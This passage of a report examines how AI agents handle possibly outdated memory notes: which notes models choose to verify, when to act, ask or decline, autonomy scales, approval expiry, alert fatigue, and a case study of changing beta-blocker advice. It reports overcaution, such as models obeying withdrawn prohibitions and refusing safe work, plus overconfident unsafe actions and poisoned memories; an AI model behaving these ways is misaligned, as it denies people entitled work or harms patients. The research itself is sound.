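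ERRAND's gain over eager checking also shrank to only 2.1 points with a weaker model, a version of Qwen3 half the size. Both models are far behind current ones. A stronger agent might benefit more from accurate notes, or it might recover by itself when a note fails. The experiments don't show which.

### Half-lives as timers

A simpler plan is to give each kind of knowledge a half-life from the literature and recheck it on that schedule. ERRAND tested this in a second simulated world, made up of software tools that changed at a range of speeds. The table gives success rates at the slowest speed and at five and ten times that speed.

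| Policy | Slowest | Five times faster | Ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule from published half-lives | 68.3% | 58.2% | 46.7% |
| Most doubtful note first | 66.0% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| ERRAND | 69.7% | 68.7% | 67.5% |
| ERRAND, told the true rate of change | 71.7% | 70.6% | 70.4% |

The schedule worked well while the world changed at about the expected speed. As change sped up, it still refreshed notes by the calendar and performed much worse than even eager checking.

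Medical half-lives could fail the same way. Suppose a hospital wants to keep q below 10% and bases its recheck timer on the 5.5-year median for systematic reviews, which gives ten months if the hazard is constant. If research on the topic then speeds up to the pace of NICE's COVID-19 drug recommendations, which lasted a median of 335 days, q reaches about 47% by the time the timer goes off. That median counts editorial changes, so the real q would be lower. The same timer would waste checks on a settled question, such as the rehydration formula that the world adopted after a 2001 review.

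An agent can still use a published half-life to set the latest date for its next check, as long as events such as a new edition or a safety alert can trigger an earlier check.

But ERRAND's ability to adapt may not transfer to medicine, because its agents got quick and reliable feedback. A delivery with the wrong fuse failed immediately. In the invented hospital, the order for 20 mg goes through without an error message, and any kidney damage appears weeks later in records kept by someone else. Prescribing therefore gives an agent very little evidence that a dose is out of date, and an agent that took each completed order as confirmation would grow more confident in a harmful rule. The agent can instead get evidence from reading, without extra lookups. When it opens the hospital's register to look up one drug, it can compare every other dose it has saved with the entries on the same page.

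### What models check when left to choose

ERRAND's scheduler had figures for how serious each mistake would be and how many actions each check would take. A language model working through a task usually has neither figure. Nakayashiki tested what models check without these figures, giving them six inherited notes and allowing two checks.

In the main scenario, the model ran marketing experiments for a software company. According to one note, a discount had attracted customers but hurt renewals and should not be used again. In half of the episodes, a later record had withdrawn this warning because the apparent loss of renewals came from an error in the original analysis. The model could request the source records behind any two notes, and a request about the discount would have returned both the old record and the correction. A competitor then cut its prices, and the model had to choose one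 of five actions. The current record listed the discount as an approved response.

In the main runs, six models checked the note with the warning in 20.1% of episodes, and in 23.1% when Nakayashiki repeated the experiment with new wording. Picking two notes at random would have included it 33.3% of the time. When Nakayashiki replaced the warning with neutral text, the same models checked the note in 66.9% and 72.9% of episodes. They seem to have treated a clear prohibition as settled.

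When someone had withdrawn the warning, the models still followed it in 77.3% of episodes in the first run and 74.7% in the second. The rate was also 74.7% in a separate scenario about choosing a supplier. In the first run, the models made the choice supported by the current record in all 32 episodes where they had checked the note, but in only 2 of the 118 where they had not.

Nakayashiki then replaced one of the two checks with a check of the critical note, keeping the budget the same. Choices that fitted the current record rose from 34 to 145 of 150. Among ten further models, most from other companies, they rose from 92 to 247 of 250. When the warning was still valid, the forced check made almost no difference, so it did not simply push models towards the discount.

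The models varied widely when the warning was out of date. Grok 4.6 missed the critical note in 12% of episodes, while gpt-oss-120b missed it in every episode. In a later run, more checks helped the six original models reach the critical note, which they did in 5.3% of episodes with one check, 17.0% with two, 41.7% with three and 88.7% with four.

In all of these errors, the models were too cautious, because they obeyed a prohibition that no longer applied. The invented hospital has the opposite problem, a permission that someone has since narrowed. The closest comparison is the neutral-text version, in episodes where the original warning still applied. The note then looked like plain support for the discount, although its source record still contained the warning against it. Models checked the note far more often, but they used the discount despite the warning in 32 of 150 episodes.

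### Telling a model what to check

Nakayashiki added one sentence telling the models to prefer checking notes that state a limit or prohibition on one of the possible actions. The store held three such notes, one of which was out of date. With two checks, the models reached the outdated note in 99.7% of episodes, up from 10.0% without the added sentence, and choices that fitted the current record rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. With one check, they reached it in 43.7% of episodes, against 33% for a random pick among the three. The instruction therefore directs models to limits but does little to help them find the one that has changed. A similar sentence telling them to prefer the oldest notes had no effect.

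In another experiment, adding dates alone did not help. Each note showed the date of the latest record behind it, and three of the six notes had newer records. Models checked the critical note in 15.3% of episodes with the dates and 19.3% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The prompt still told models that they would receive the "original" record, which may have made the newer dates seem irrelevant.

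Dates may work better when a model is also told how to use them. When told to prefer checking limits that had a newer record, models allowed a single check used it on the outdated note 98.7% of the time. Only one note in the store fit that rule, so this shows that models can follow the rule, but not that the rule would lead them to the right note in a larger store.

The effect of such instructions was sensitive to their wording. In *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory*, Nakayashiki (2026) allowed models one check and added a line to the store about what to verify first. The line gave the critical note's number, a reason for choosing it (that it could invalidate a direction the model was not planning to take), or both. The table shows how many times out of 40 each of three of the models then checked that note. The counts come from several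 runs.

| Model | No instruction | Number | Reason | Reason and number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13 | 13 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Across six models, an instruction that gave the reason worked in 91.2% of episodes, compared with 56.2% for an instruction that gave the number and 1.7% for no instruction. Without an instruction, 88.3% of the models' checks were on the note that supported their current plan. On nine other models, giving the reason had no clear advantage over giving the number. In a version of the test that continued until the model made a decision, giving the reason moved Opus 5's choices towards the current record and Fable 5.1's away from it.

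A developer who relies on one sentence in a prompt would have to retest it with every new model. It is safer for the software around the agent to fetch the critical record, since nearly every model that received the correction used it. Nakayashiki knew in advance which records were critical, but the software would have to identify them. Wang and colleagues report that AMV-Guard found 92% to 96% of the critical facts behind an action in unfamiliar settings, although harmful actions still got through in 8% to 15% of those cases.

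### How far the two approaches agree

ERRAND shows how much an agent that knows the stakes can gain by choosing its checks well. In Nakayashiki's experiments, models that weren't told the stakes chose badly. Neither study tested a model that had to work out the stakes for itself.

Nakayashiki's results also don't prove that a prohibition is the best thing to check on average, because the 75% error rate comes only from episodes in which the warning was out of date. Suppose the discount would gain 2 if allowed, and the agent will obey the warning unless it checks. If there is a 2% chance that someone has withdrawn the warning, checking it is worth 0.04, and the agent may well have better uses for its time. At 22%, the check is worth 0.44. Nakayashiki makes the same reservation and does not call the models' choices irrational in general.

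Both lines of work used budgets that the researchers set, and the results depended heavily on the size of those budgets. Nakayashiki's models mostly found the critical note by themselves once they could check four of the six. In a separate simulation by ERRAND's researchers, the order of checks made no difference when the budget was large enough to cover every worthwhile check. So a hospital should try to make checks quick before it builds an elaborate way of ranking them. If software can compare every saved dose with a machine-readable register in a second, the agent doesn't need to choose which doses to check and can spend its limited time on questions that require reading, such as whether a new trial applies.

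### A practical order

The agent can rank the checks that are still slow by their value relative to the time they take. The table ranks the checks for five separate tasks in the invented hospital, using made-up figures. Each task relies on one note, and each check shows only whether that note is still correct.

| Note | q | g | L | Value of check | Minutes | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
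| Tablet strength | 0.05 | 2 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| Painkiller dose | 0.22 | 2 | 10 | 1.56 | 1 | 1.56 |
| Table of drug interactions | 0.10 | 2 | 20 | 1.80 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Clinic's opening hours | 0.40 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Old dosing leaflet | 0.97 | 2 | 10 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 |

An agent that started with the most doubtful notes would spend its first 1.2 minutes checking the leaflet and the opening hours, for a total value of 0.14. If it started from the top of the table instead, it would spend its first 1.1 minutes checking the tablet strength and the dose, for a total value of 2.06.

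These figures depend on g and L, which someone has to supply. A hospital's clinicians should set them, at least in rough classes such as "inconvenient", "harmful" and "irreversible", and review them regularly. If they set L too low for some kind of mistake, the agent will quietly stop checking for it. With those classes in place, a reasonable procedure is:

1. List the notes that could change the planned action if they were wrong. Include notes that rule out a good alternative, since models tend to skip those, and permissions that could cause serious harm if someone has narrowed them.
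2. Use the free evidence first, such as version numbers, status lines and registers that the agent has already opened for another purpose.
3. Have the software fetch the current record for any note behind an irreversible or dangerous action, so that this check does not depend on the model's choice.
4. Rank the remaining checks by value per minute, multiplied by the number of times the agent expects to use the note. Treat checks that are only useful together as one item.
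5. Update q after each result, rank the checks again, and stop when the next one costs more than it is worth.

The agent should also use a small part of its budget to recheck notes picked at random, because the ranking relies on its estimates of q, which also need testing.

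## When should an agent act alone, ask a person, or do nothing?

Even after an agent makes its most valuable checks, there is usually still some chance q that the rule behind its action is out of date. The agent can act anyway, ask a person to approve the action, or leave the task undone. The best choice depends on the same gains and losses that determine the value of a check.

### Two thresholds

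As before, acting on an unchecked rule is worth (1 − q)g − qL, where g is the gain if the rule still holds and L the loss if it does not. This beats doing nothing, which counts as zero, when

q < g/(g + L).

With g = 2 and L = 10, the boundary is 2/12, or 0.167. An agent with nobody to ask should act below this boundary and do nothing above it.

Suppose the agent can also ask a reviewer who always knows the current answer and approves the action only if the rule holds. If the reviewer's time and the wait reduce the payoff by c, asking has an expected value of (1 − q)g − c. Asking is better than acting alone when q is above c/L, and better than doing nothing when q is below 1 − c/g. With c = 1, the agent should act alone when q is below 0.10, ask when q is between 0.10 and 0.50, and do nothing when q is above 0.50.

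When q is above 0.50, the reviewer would reject most requests and approve too few to make asking worthwhile. But if the reviewer can also supply the correct dose, asking is worth g − c = 1 whatever q is, so the agent should ask whenever q is above 0.083 and never has a reason to do nothing. When the agent requests approval, it should therefore also ask for the current rule.

### Reviewers who rely on memory

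If the reviewer instead misses half of the outdated rules, asking is worth 2(1 − q) − 5q − 1, or 1 − 7q, while acting alone is still worth 2 − 12q. Asking is better than acting alone only when q is above 0.20, and better than doing nothing only when q is below 0.143. No q meets both conditions, so asking is never the best choice. Acting alone is best when q is below 0.167, and doing nothing is best when q is above it.

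In general, if the reviewer catches a share s of outdated rules, asking is the best choice for some values of q only if

c < s × gL/(g + L).

A perfect check is worth at most gL/(g + L), which is 1.67 here. With c = 1, asking is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches more than 60% of outdated rules. A reviewer who catches half would be worth asking if c were below 0.83.

It is unclear how many outdated rules a real reviewer would catch, because the physicians in Google's study saw no advice from superseded guidelines. A doctor who learned the 20 mg dose from the January 2024 protocol would probably think the agent's order was correct. Both would be relying on the same outdated protocol, so the doctor's review would add almost nothing.

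The reviewer therefore has to consult the current source. The agent can help by including in its request the old rule and its date, the register's current entry, and the reason for doubt. If the register is offline, the reviewer needs another way to find the current rule, such as calling the pharmacy.

### What moves the boundaries

The table shows how the boundaries move when one part of the starting case changes. The reviewer is perfect in every row.

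| Situation | Act alone | Ask | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | q below 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.50 | above 0.50 |
| Harm is ten times worse (L = 100) | below 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.50 | above 0.50 |
| One decision covers 100 patients (g = 200, L = 1,000) | below 0.001 | 0.001 to 0.995 | above 0.995 |
| Leaving the patient untreated costs 4 | below 0.17 | 0.17 to 0.83 | above 0.83 |

Irreversible harm raises L, which lowers the boundary for acting alone and makes the reviewer's accuracy more important. With L = 100, a reviewer who misses only 5% of outdated rules lowers the upper boundary for asking from 0.50 to 0.14.

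An action that can be undone is safer only if someone notices the mistake in time. Suppose a pharmacist's routine check catches 90% of wrong orders before release, and cancelling an order carries a loss of 0.5. The average loss from an outdated rule then falls from 10 to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.45, and the agent can act without asking if q is at most 0.58. If the pharmacist catches none, being able to cancel doesn't reduce the loss. Kidney damage may appear weeks after the order, too late for cancelling to help.

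When one decision affects many people, the gain and the loss grow in proportion, so the boundary between acting and doing nothing stays at 0.167. But the burden of asking a reviewer one question stays about the same, so asking becomes the best choice for almost any q. An agent should therefore nearly always ask before changing the hospital's standard dose, even if it may renew a single order by itself.

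Delay affects the boundaries in two ways. If the patient suffers without the drug, doing nothing has a negative value, and the agent should accept more risk before it declines. The last row assumes that a patient whose order the reviewer rejects also goes untreated. If waiting for the reviewer is harmful, c rises. In the starting case, once c reaches 1.67, asking is not worthwhile at any q.

### Five grades of autonomy

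Besides acting alone, asking a person or doing nothing, an agent can make the action reversible or recheck the rule. The invented hospital can illustrate all five options.

| Grade | When it fits | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Act | q is below c/L | The register, which the agent has just read, lists the protocol as current |
| Act only in reversible ways | q is higher, but someone will catch a mistake before it does harm | Prepare a pending order for the pharmacist to release |
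| Recheck, then act | A check is worth its cost and can settle the question | Open the register, which the agent last read in February |
| Propose for approval | No available check settles the question, or the decision needs someone's authority | A new trial conflicts with the protocol, so send both to the doctor |
| Decline | No action is acceptable, or asking costs more than it is worth | No current rule covers this patient, so pass the case to the clinic and explain why |

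Several published schemes also grade agents by how much they may do without a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five levels after the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. With an approver, the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action. An observer can only read the logs and use an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues treat the level as the developer's decision, separate from the agent's ability, so a very capable agent may still have to consult its user before every action.

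"Propose for approval" corresponds to their approver level and to level A2 in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). Agents on that paper's scale can observe (A0), propose (A1), act after approval (A2), act within set bounds (A3) or delegate work to other agents (A4). *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) uses some of the same labels for different things. Its A3 agents act under supervision and can be interrupted and reversed, while its A4 agents may take irreversible actions unsupervised. A hospital therefore can't tell what an "A4" product is allowed to do unless it knows which scale the label comes from.

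In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) put reversibility on a separate scale that measures what an agent can affect. The top two levels distinguish changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts and pending records, from those that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. They point out that reversibility depends on the action itself, so a person's approval does not make a payment easier to recover.

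"Recheck, then act" has no clear counterpart in these schemes because they describe who is involved and what the agent can affect, rather than how good its evidence is. They also usually set one level for an agent or a type of work, while under the five grades, two orders on the same morning can be treated differently. A hospital could use both. A published level would limit what the agent may ever do, and q would determine how much of that it does in a given case.

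### Acting only if every plausible state is safe

Applying the thresholds requires a number for q. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) proposes a rule that lists the possible states of the world and lets an agent act only if the action is safe in all of them. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to delete temporary files and send a completion note. The agent's memory records a folder as disposable and an address as the approved recipient.

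Both memories may be right, the folder may now hold shared results, or the address may be outdated or planted by an attacker. Deleting is unsafe if the results are shared, and sending is unsafe if the address is bad, so the agent may do neither yet. Checking who owns the folder can rule out shared results, and looking up the recipient can rule out a bad address, but asking the user "are you sure?" may rule out neither.

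The procedure has five steps:

1. List the states that would change whether an action is safe, and remove any that contradict firm evidence.
2. Score how badly each remaining state fits the evidence, including the age and origin of the agent's records, and drop those above a cutoff.
3. Act if some action is safe in every state that is left.
4. If none is, make the check that should remove the most obstacles to acting for its cost, then start again.
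5. If no check is worth making or the budget has run out, defer when evidence will arrive later, escalate when the decision needs someone's authority, and abstain when no safe action seems possible.

The system sets the cutoff using past cases in which the true state is known. With 99 such cases and a target risk α of 5%, it sorts the scores of the true states and uses the 95th smallest. If a new case resembles the old ones, its true state will survive the cutoff at least 95% of the time. When it survives, the agent acts only if the action is safe in that state, so the chance of an unsafe action is at most α. If the list in step 1 leaves out the true state with probability β, the limit becomes α + β.

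Akewar and Ranjan tested this in a simulator with outdated, conflicting, poisoned and no longer authorised memories. The target risk was 5%.

| Method | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the most plausible state | 41.2% | 58.8% |
| Check one state at random, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| SafeCommit without checks | 2.5% | 44.7% |
| SafeCommit with up to two checks | 2.6% | 97.4% |

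Without checks, the rule avoids harm largely by making the agent refuse to act, which happened in 52.8% of cases. Adding an average of 0.55 checks per case removed the refusals. For outdated memories alone, the rate of unsafe actions was 24.1% when the agent acted on the most plausible state and 1.2% with the full method.

The guarantee covers all decisions, including refusals. Without checks, the system acted in 47.2% of cases, so about 5.3% of its actions were unsafe, slightly above the 5% target. A hospital that cares about the orders an agent places should directly measure the share of them that are unsafe.

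The test used no language model. The simulator supplied the possible states and every check gave a correct answer, so the results show that the rule works when its inputs are good. When Akewar and Ranjan left the true state off the list of possible states in about 10% of cases, unsafe actions rose to 10.1%. Checks can't help in those cases, because they only distinguish between states on the list. If an agent never considers that the dose might now depend on age, it could rule out every other problem and still order 20 mg for a patient of 81.

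The guarantee also applies to one decision at a time, so an agent that makes hundreds should be expected to take some unsafe actions. The rule for deciding whether to act treats minor and fatal mistakes alike. Akewar and Ranjan recommend calibrating separately by type of action and severity, so that a cutoff meant for reversible file edits is not applied to payments.

### Between the check and the action

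As Heng's tests showed, even a correct check can be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. This is a long-known problem in computer security, where an attacker can change a file just after a program has checked it. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for the problem in 66 realistic agent tasks, such as banking and calendar work, that needed at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later step relied on information that an earlier step had read and that could have changed in between.

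The study tested three defences. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools caught 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences and 14% of those the agent planned itself. Merging two tools into one cut the average gap between the check and the action from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

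With all three in place, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three tasks in 66. The merged tools helped the most, but they suit steps that software can run back to back. They can't close a gap of several hours while an order waits for a doctor's approval. In that case, the software has to check again when it carries out the action.

### Which changes should stop an action?

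The simplest final check is whether anything has changed since the agent last looked, but many changes are harmless. Correcting a phone number on the painkiller protocol, for example, doesn't affect the dose. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared three kinds of check on 16 database operations, such as deleting files and granting access. The first blocked an action if anything in the system had changed, the second if the relevant record had changed, and the third only if a stated condition for the action no longer held.

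All three prevented every unsafe action that the stated conditions covered. But across 1,600 harmless changes, the first blocked every action, the second blocked 80%, and the third blocked none. An agent that stops whenever something changes will therefore refuse a lot of safe work.

The third check depends on someone stating the conditions. When Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the conditions did not mention, including an expired approval, the check let all five through. The check for changes to the record stopped three and missed two that involved other records. A cautious design would allow changes known to be harmless, such as a new phone number, and send any other change to a person or a fuller check.

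The final check also has to happen in the same step as the action. When the researchers forced a change between the check and the action, 45.5% of actions were unsafe, the same as with no check. In runs with more natural timing, at most 0.2% of actions were unsafe when the software checked first, because the gap was so short. Even a combined step can miss a change that another program is still saving. In one test, an agent deleted a file while another program was adding a reference to it. The deletion went wrong in all 100 trials, but making both programs wait for the same lock fixed the problem.

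The software should record which version the agent read instead of relying on the model to report it. When the check used the version number that the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe actions. The rate was 14.7% for Phi-4-mini, which often wrote the wrong number. When the check used the number that the software had recorded, no decisions led to unsafe actions.

The notice an agent receives after a block also affects whether it tries again. Four small models received different notices in cases where no retry was safe. When the notice contained only the fact that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the record, they retried 48.2% of the time. The rate fell to 26.6% when the notice contained the current record, to 5.2% when it also indicated that a condition had failed, and to 1.6% when it named the condition and its current value. This supports the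 earlier suggestion that a warning should point to the replacement, although these tests involved blocked actions rather than outdated documents.

### Approvals expire

Approval from a person or a model is based on what was true when they checked, so it can go out of date like any other record. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) studied this in five simulated systems that adjust themselves while running, such as a sensor network and a job scheduler. Of the actions that were acceptable when approved, 3.4% to 24.7% were no longer acceptable eight simulator steps later.

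Their remedy estimates how long each approval will last by dividing the distance between the current reading and the safety limit by the recent speed of change. Suppose a network may lose at most 10% of its data packets and currently loses 4%, and the loss rate has lately changed by about one percentage point per step. An approval should then last about six steps, so the system will not use one that takes eight steps to arrive. This lowered the share of expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%.

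In the one system where Shraga and colleagues compared overall performance, the method removed expired approvals without reducing performance, while a fixed deadline for every approval made it clearly worse. But the estimate fails if conditions change abruptly, as dosing rules do. A hospital's dose stays at 20 mg until the day it becomes 10 mg, so its past movement doesn't help predict how long an approval will last.

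Their idea of a "freshness contract" does transfer to a hospital. An approval should record the action, the circumstances the approver saw, when they were observed, when the approval expires or needs another check, and what happens if it has expired. Its age should be counted from when the circumstances were observed, not from when the approver signed. If a doctor approves an order on Friday using a register page from Monday, the approval is already four days old. The approval should also name the protocol version, so that the ordering software can reject it once a newer version is in force.

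### Too many warnings

The most practical objection to asking a person for approval is that people ignore frequent warnings, so asking may protect nobody. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of software that warns clinicians about drug interactions. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the warnings on average, with rates from 55.4% to 95.7% in individual studies. Feng and colleagues worry that agents' users may similarly approve requests without reading them.

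Many overrides are reasonable because the doctor has information the software lacks. Estimates of the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across studies. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* and found that only one defined alert fatigue in a measurable way. They recommend looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses, since a high override rate may just mean that the warnings are poor.

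People seem less likely to accept warnings when they receive more of them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians, who typically received over 4,000 care reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept one. They were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats for the same patient. But acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, and seeing more patients did not affect acceptance. The study was observational, so the clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways.

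If the quality of approvals fell this much, asking would soon stop being worthwhile. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of outdated rules when the agent asks one question per visit, and each extra question cuts that rate by 30%. The reviewer would catch 63% with two questions and only 44% with three, which is below the 60% that makes asking worthwhile in the starting case. This is only an illustration, because the 30% figure is for accepting reminders, not detecting outdated rules.

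The agent should ask fewer and better questions. The threshold c/L already rules out asking about trivial risks, and c should include the attention that each question takes from the next one. The agent can also ask about a rule instead of an order. If 14 renewals depend on the same protocol, one question with a recorded answer can replace 14 nearly identical ones until the protocol changes. Developers can test whether reviewers are still paying attention by occasionally including a request that relies on a rule known to be outdated, provided the software blocks that order whatever the reviewer decides.

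### Harm from holding back

Blocking an action outright keeps clinicians from ignoring a warning, but it can harm patients by delaying treatment they need. Penn Medicine describes a trial in which nearly 2,000 clinicians received either an alert that almost completely blocked a dangerous combination of two drugs or the usual contact from a pharmacist. Clinicians dropped the order after 57.2% of the alerts in the first group, compared with 13.5% in the second. The university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients in the first group had received needed treatment late.

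An agent that declines to act whenever it is unsure could cause the same harm less visibly, because nobody sees an order it never placed. EA-Graph refuses to answer when any supporting fact is stale, which suits a coding agent better than one responsible for a patient's medicine. Shraga and colleagues also warn that holding back an action is not inherently safe.

The first reply is to count the harm of delay when setting the boundaries, as the last row of the earlier table does. The second is that when an agent declines to act, it should hand the case over to a named person and tell them what it did not do, why, and how soon someone has to decide. Clinicians can also agree in advance on a fallback for urgent cases, so that the agent doesn't have to invent a dose when the register is offline.

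### When q itself is wrong

All of these rules fail if q is wrong, and a model's confidence is a poor estimate of it. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, models put 87% of their proposals in the highest of ten confidence bands, although carrying them out directly was unsafe about 40% of the time. Confidence was hardly better than chance at separating safe actions from unsafe ones, because the models had no information about the changes that made their actions unsafe. A more capable model would also lack this information unless it checked again. The agent should therefore estimate q from measured rates, provenance records and the results of checks.

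An uncertain estimate of q does less damage than one that is consistently too low. If the agent thinks q is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.25, it can use the average, 0.15, and ask. But if it estimates 0.08 when the truth is 0.40, it acts alone, which is worth −2.8 on average, when asking would have been worth 0.2. Overestimating q does less harm. If the agent asks because it estimates 0.15 when the truth is 0.02, it loses only 0.8 compared with acting alone. When developers suspect a bias but don't know its direction, they should prefer the higher estimate, as long as reviewers can keep up with the questions.

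For the most dangerous actions, the decision to stop should not depend on the agent's estimate. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, which stops the work at a fixed step however confident the agent is, from an escalation, which the agent starts when it has doubts. An irreversible order needs a checkpoint, while escalation is enough where the agent would do little harm by missing a reason for doubt.

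The agent's record can then be used to set how much it may do alone in future. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) gives an agent a separate level of autonomy for each skill. The system lowers a level automatically when the quality of the work drops, and raises it only with evidence of competence and a person's recorded authorisation. If an audit found that an agent had underestimated q for cardiovascular guidelines, the hospital could likewise require approval for cardiovascular orders and let the agent keep renewing others alone.

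## How would these rules have handled a real change in heart-attack treatment?

Advice on beta-blockers after a heart attack has changed much less neatly than the invented painkiller rule, which went out of date for a clear reason and had a dated replacement. Beta-blockers block the effects of adrenaline and related hormones on the heart, so it beats more slowly and less forcefully and needs less oxygen. For decades, doctors gave them to nearly everyone who survived a heart attack. Since April 2024, trials have found little or no benefit for patients whose hearts still pump normally. By the end of August 2026, neither the main US guideline on heart attacks nor the European one had changed its advice for these patients.

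Doctors measure how well the heart pumps by the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in its main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. In most of the research on this question, 50% or more counts as normal, 40% to 49% as mildly reduced, and anything lower as reduced.

### The older trials

*Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Cosentino, Cutore and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence behind the old advice. In an early trial of propranolol, 7.2% of patients on the drug died, compared with 9.8% on a placebo. In a Norwegian trial of timolol, 14.4% of patients on the drug had another heart attack, compared with 20.1% on a placebo. A meta-analysis from the late 1990s found a 23% reduction in deaths, and guidelines recommended lifelong treatment for every survivor who could take beta-blockers.

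The benefit was never uniform. In COMMIT, a trial of over 45,000 patients, doctors injected metoprolol soon after the heart attack and then gave tablets. The drug lowered the odds of another heart attack by 18% but raised the risk of cardiogenic shock, in which the heart can't pump enough blood, by 30%. Overall, it made no clear difference. Another trial, CAPRICORN, enrolled only stable patients with an ejection fraction of 40% or less and found a clear benefit. The treatment is widely accepted for that group.

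Most of these trials predate modern care. Doctors now reopen the blocked artery quickly, which limits damage to the heart, and prescribe statins and stronger drugs against clotting. The old results are still valid for the patients who took part, but a typical patient today differs from those patients, so the results may not apply and the advice based on them may be out of date.

### The new trials

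Three large trials compared starting a beta-blocker soon after a heart attack with not starting one. *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction and Preserved Ejection Fraction* (Yndigegn, Lindahl and colleagues, 2024) reported REDUCE-AMI, which took place mostly in Sweden. On August 30, 2025, the European Society of Cardiology (2025) announced the results of REBOOT, from Spain and Italy. *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction in Patients without Heart Failure* (Munkhaugen, Kristensen and Halvorsen, 2025), published the same day, reported BETAMI-DANBLOCK, from Norway and Denmark.

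Two further analyses pooled individual patients' data from these trials and a smaller trial, CAPITAL-RCT. *β blockers after myocardial infarction with mildly reduced ejection fraction* (2025) also came out on August 30, and *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction* (2025) followed on November 9. In the table, a hazard ratio below 1 means fewer deaths and other serious events with a beta-blocker.

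| Study | Patients | Ejection fraction | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REDUCE-AMI, April 2024 | 5,020 | 50% or more | 0.96 (0.79 to 1.16) |
| REBOOT, August 2025 | 8,505 | Above 40% | 1.04 (0.89 to 1.22) |
| BETAMI-DANBLOCK, August 2025 | 5,574 | 40% or more | 0.85 (0.75 to 0.98) |
| Pooled analysis, August 2025 | 1,885 | 40% to 49% | 0.75 (0.58 to 0.97) |
| Pooled analysis, November 2025 | 17,801 | 50% or more | 0.97 (0.87 to 1.07) |

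REDUCE-AMI's confidence interval excludes the 25% reduction the trial was designed to detect, but not a 20% reduction. The trial therefore cast doubt on the old advice without disproving it.

The results of REBOOT and BETAMI-DANBLOCK seem to conflict. *The prognostic impact of beta blockers in ischemic heart failure* attributes much of the variation between trials to their design and to which events each trial counted. BETAMI-DANBLOCK counted strokes, serious heart-rhythm problems and unplanned procedures to reopen arteries, as well as deaths, heart attacks and heart failure. But the results also differed for new heart attacks alone, which both trials measured, with a hazard ratio of 0.73 in BETAMI-DANBLOCK and 1.01 in REBOOT.

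*Treatment Effect of Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* suggests two other reasons. BETAMI-DANBLOCK had more patients with a mildly reduced ejection fraction, and fewer of its patients took other protective drugs. The difference in ejection fraction can't explain much, because such patients made up about 15% of BETAMI-DANBLOCK and 12% of REBOOT in the pooled data. The difference in other drugs is a plausible explanation but untested. The results could also differ by chance. If the true effect were the same in both trials, their main results would differ this much about 6% of the time.

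In the pooled analyses, patients with an ejection fraction of 40% to 49% had 32.6 events per 1,000 patient-years with a beta-blocker and 43.0 without. That is about one fewer event for every 96 patients treated for a year. Among patients with a normal ejection fraction, 8.1% had an event with the drug and 8.3% without it, though the confidence interval includes a relative reduction of up to 13%.

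### Stopping the drug

The evidence also conflicts on a separate question, whether to stop a beta-blocker that a patient has taken for years. *Beta-Blocker Interruption or Continuation after Myocardial Infarction* (2024) reports ABYSS, a French trial of 3,698 patients with an ejection fraction of at least 40%, whose heart attacks had typically occurred about three years earlier. Of those who stopped, 23.8% died, had a heart attack or stroke, or went to hospital for a cardiovascular reason, compared with 21.1% of those who continued. The hazard ratio was 1.16 (1.01 to 1.33). The researchers could not rule out an increase of 3 percentage points, the limit they had set in advance for calling stopping acceptable.

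In March 2026, *Discontinuation of Beta-Blocker Therapy after Myocardial Infarction* reported the results of SMART-DECISION, a Korean trial of 2,540 patients that reached the opposite conclusion to ABYSS. The hazard ratio for stopping was 0.80 (0.57 to 1.13), and the researchers had decided to accept an upper bound of up to 1.4. ABYSS would have met that limit too, so the difference in conclusions depends partly on how much extra risk each team was willing to accept. The trials also counted different events. Cosentino and colleagues describe a pooled analysis of both trials with a hazard ratio of 1.09 (0.97 to 1.24), where the upper bound was just below the analysis's limit of 1.25.

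### What the guidelines advised

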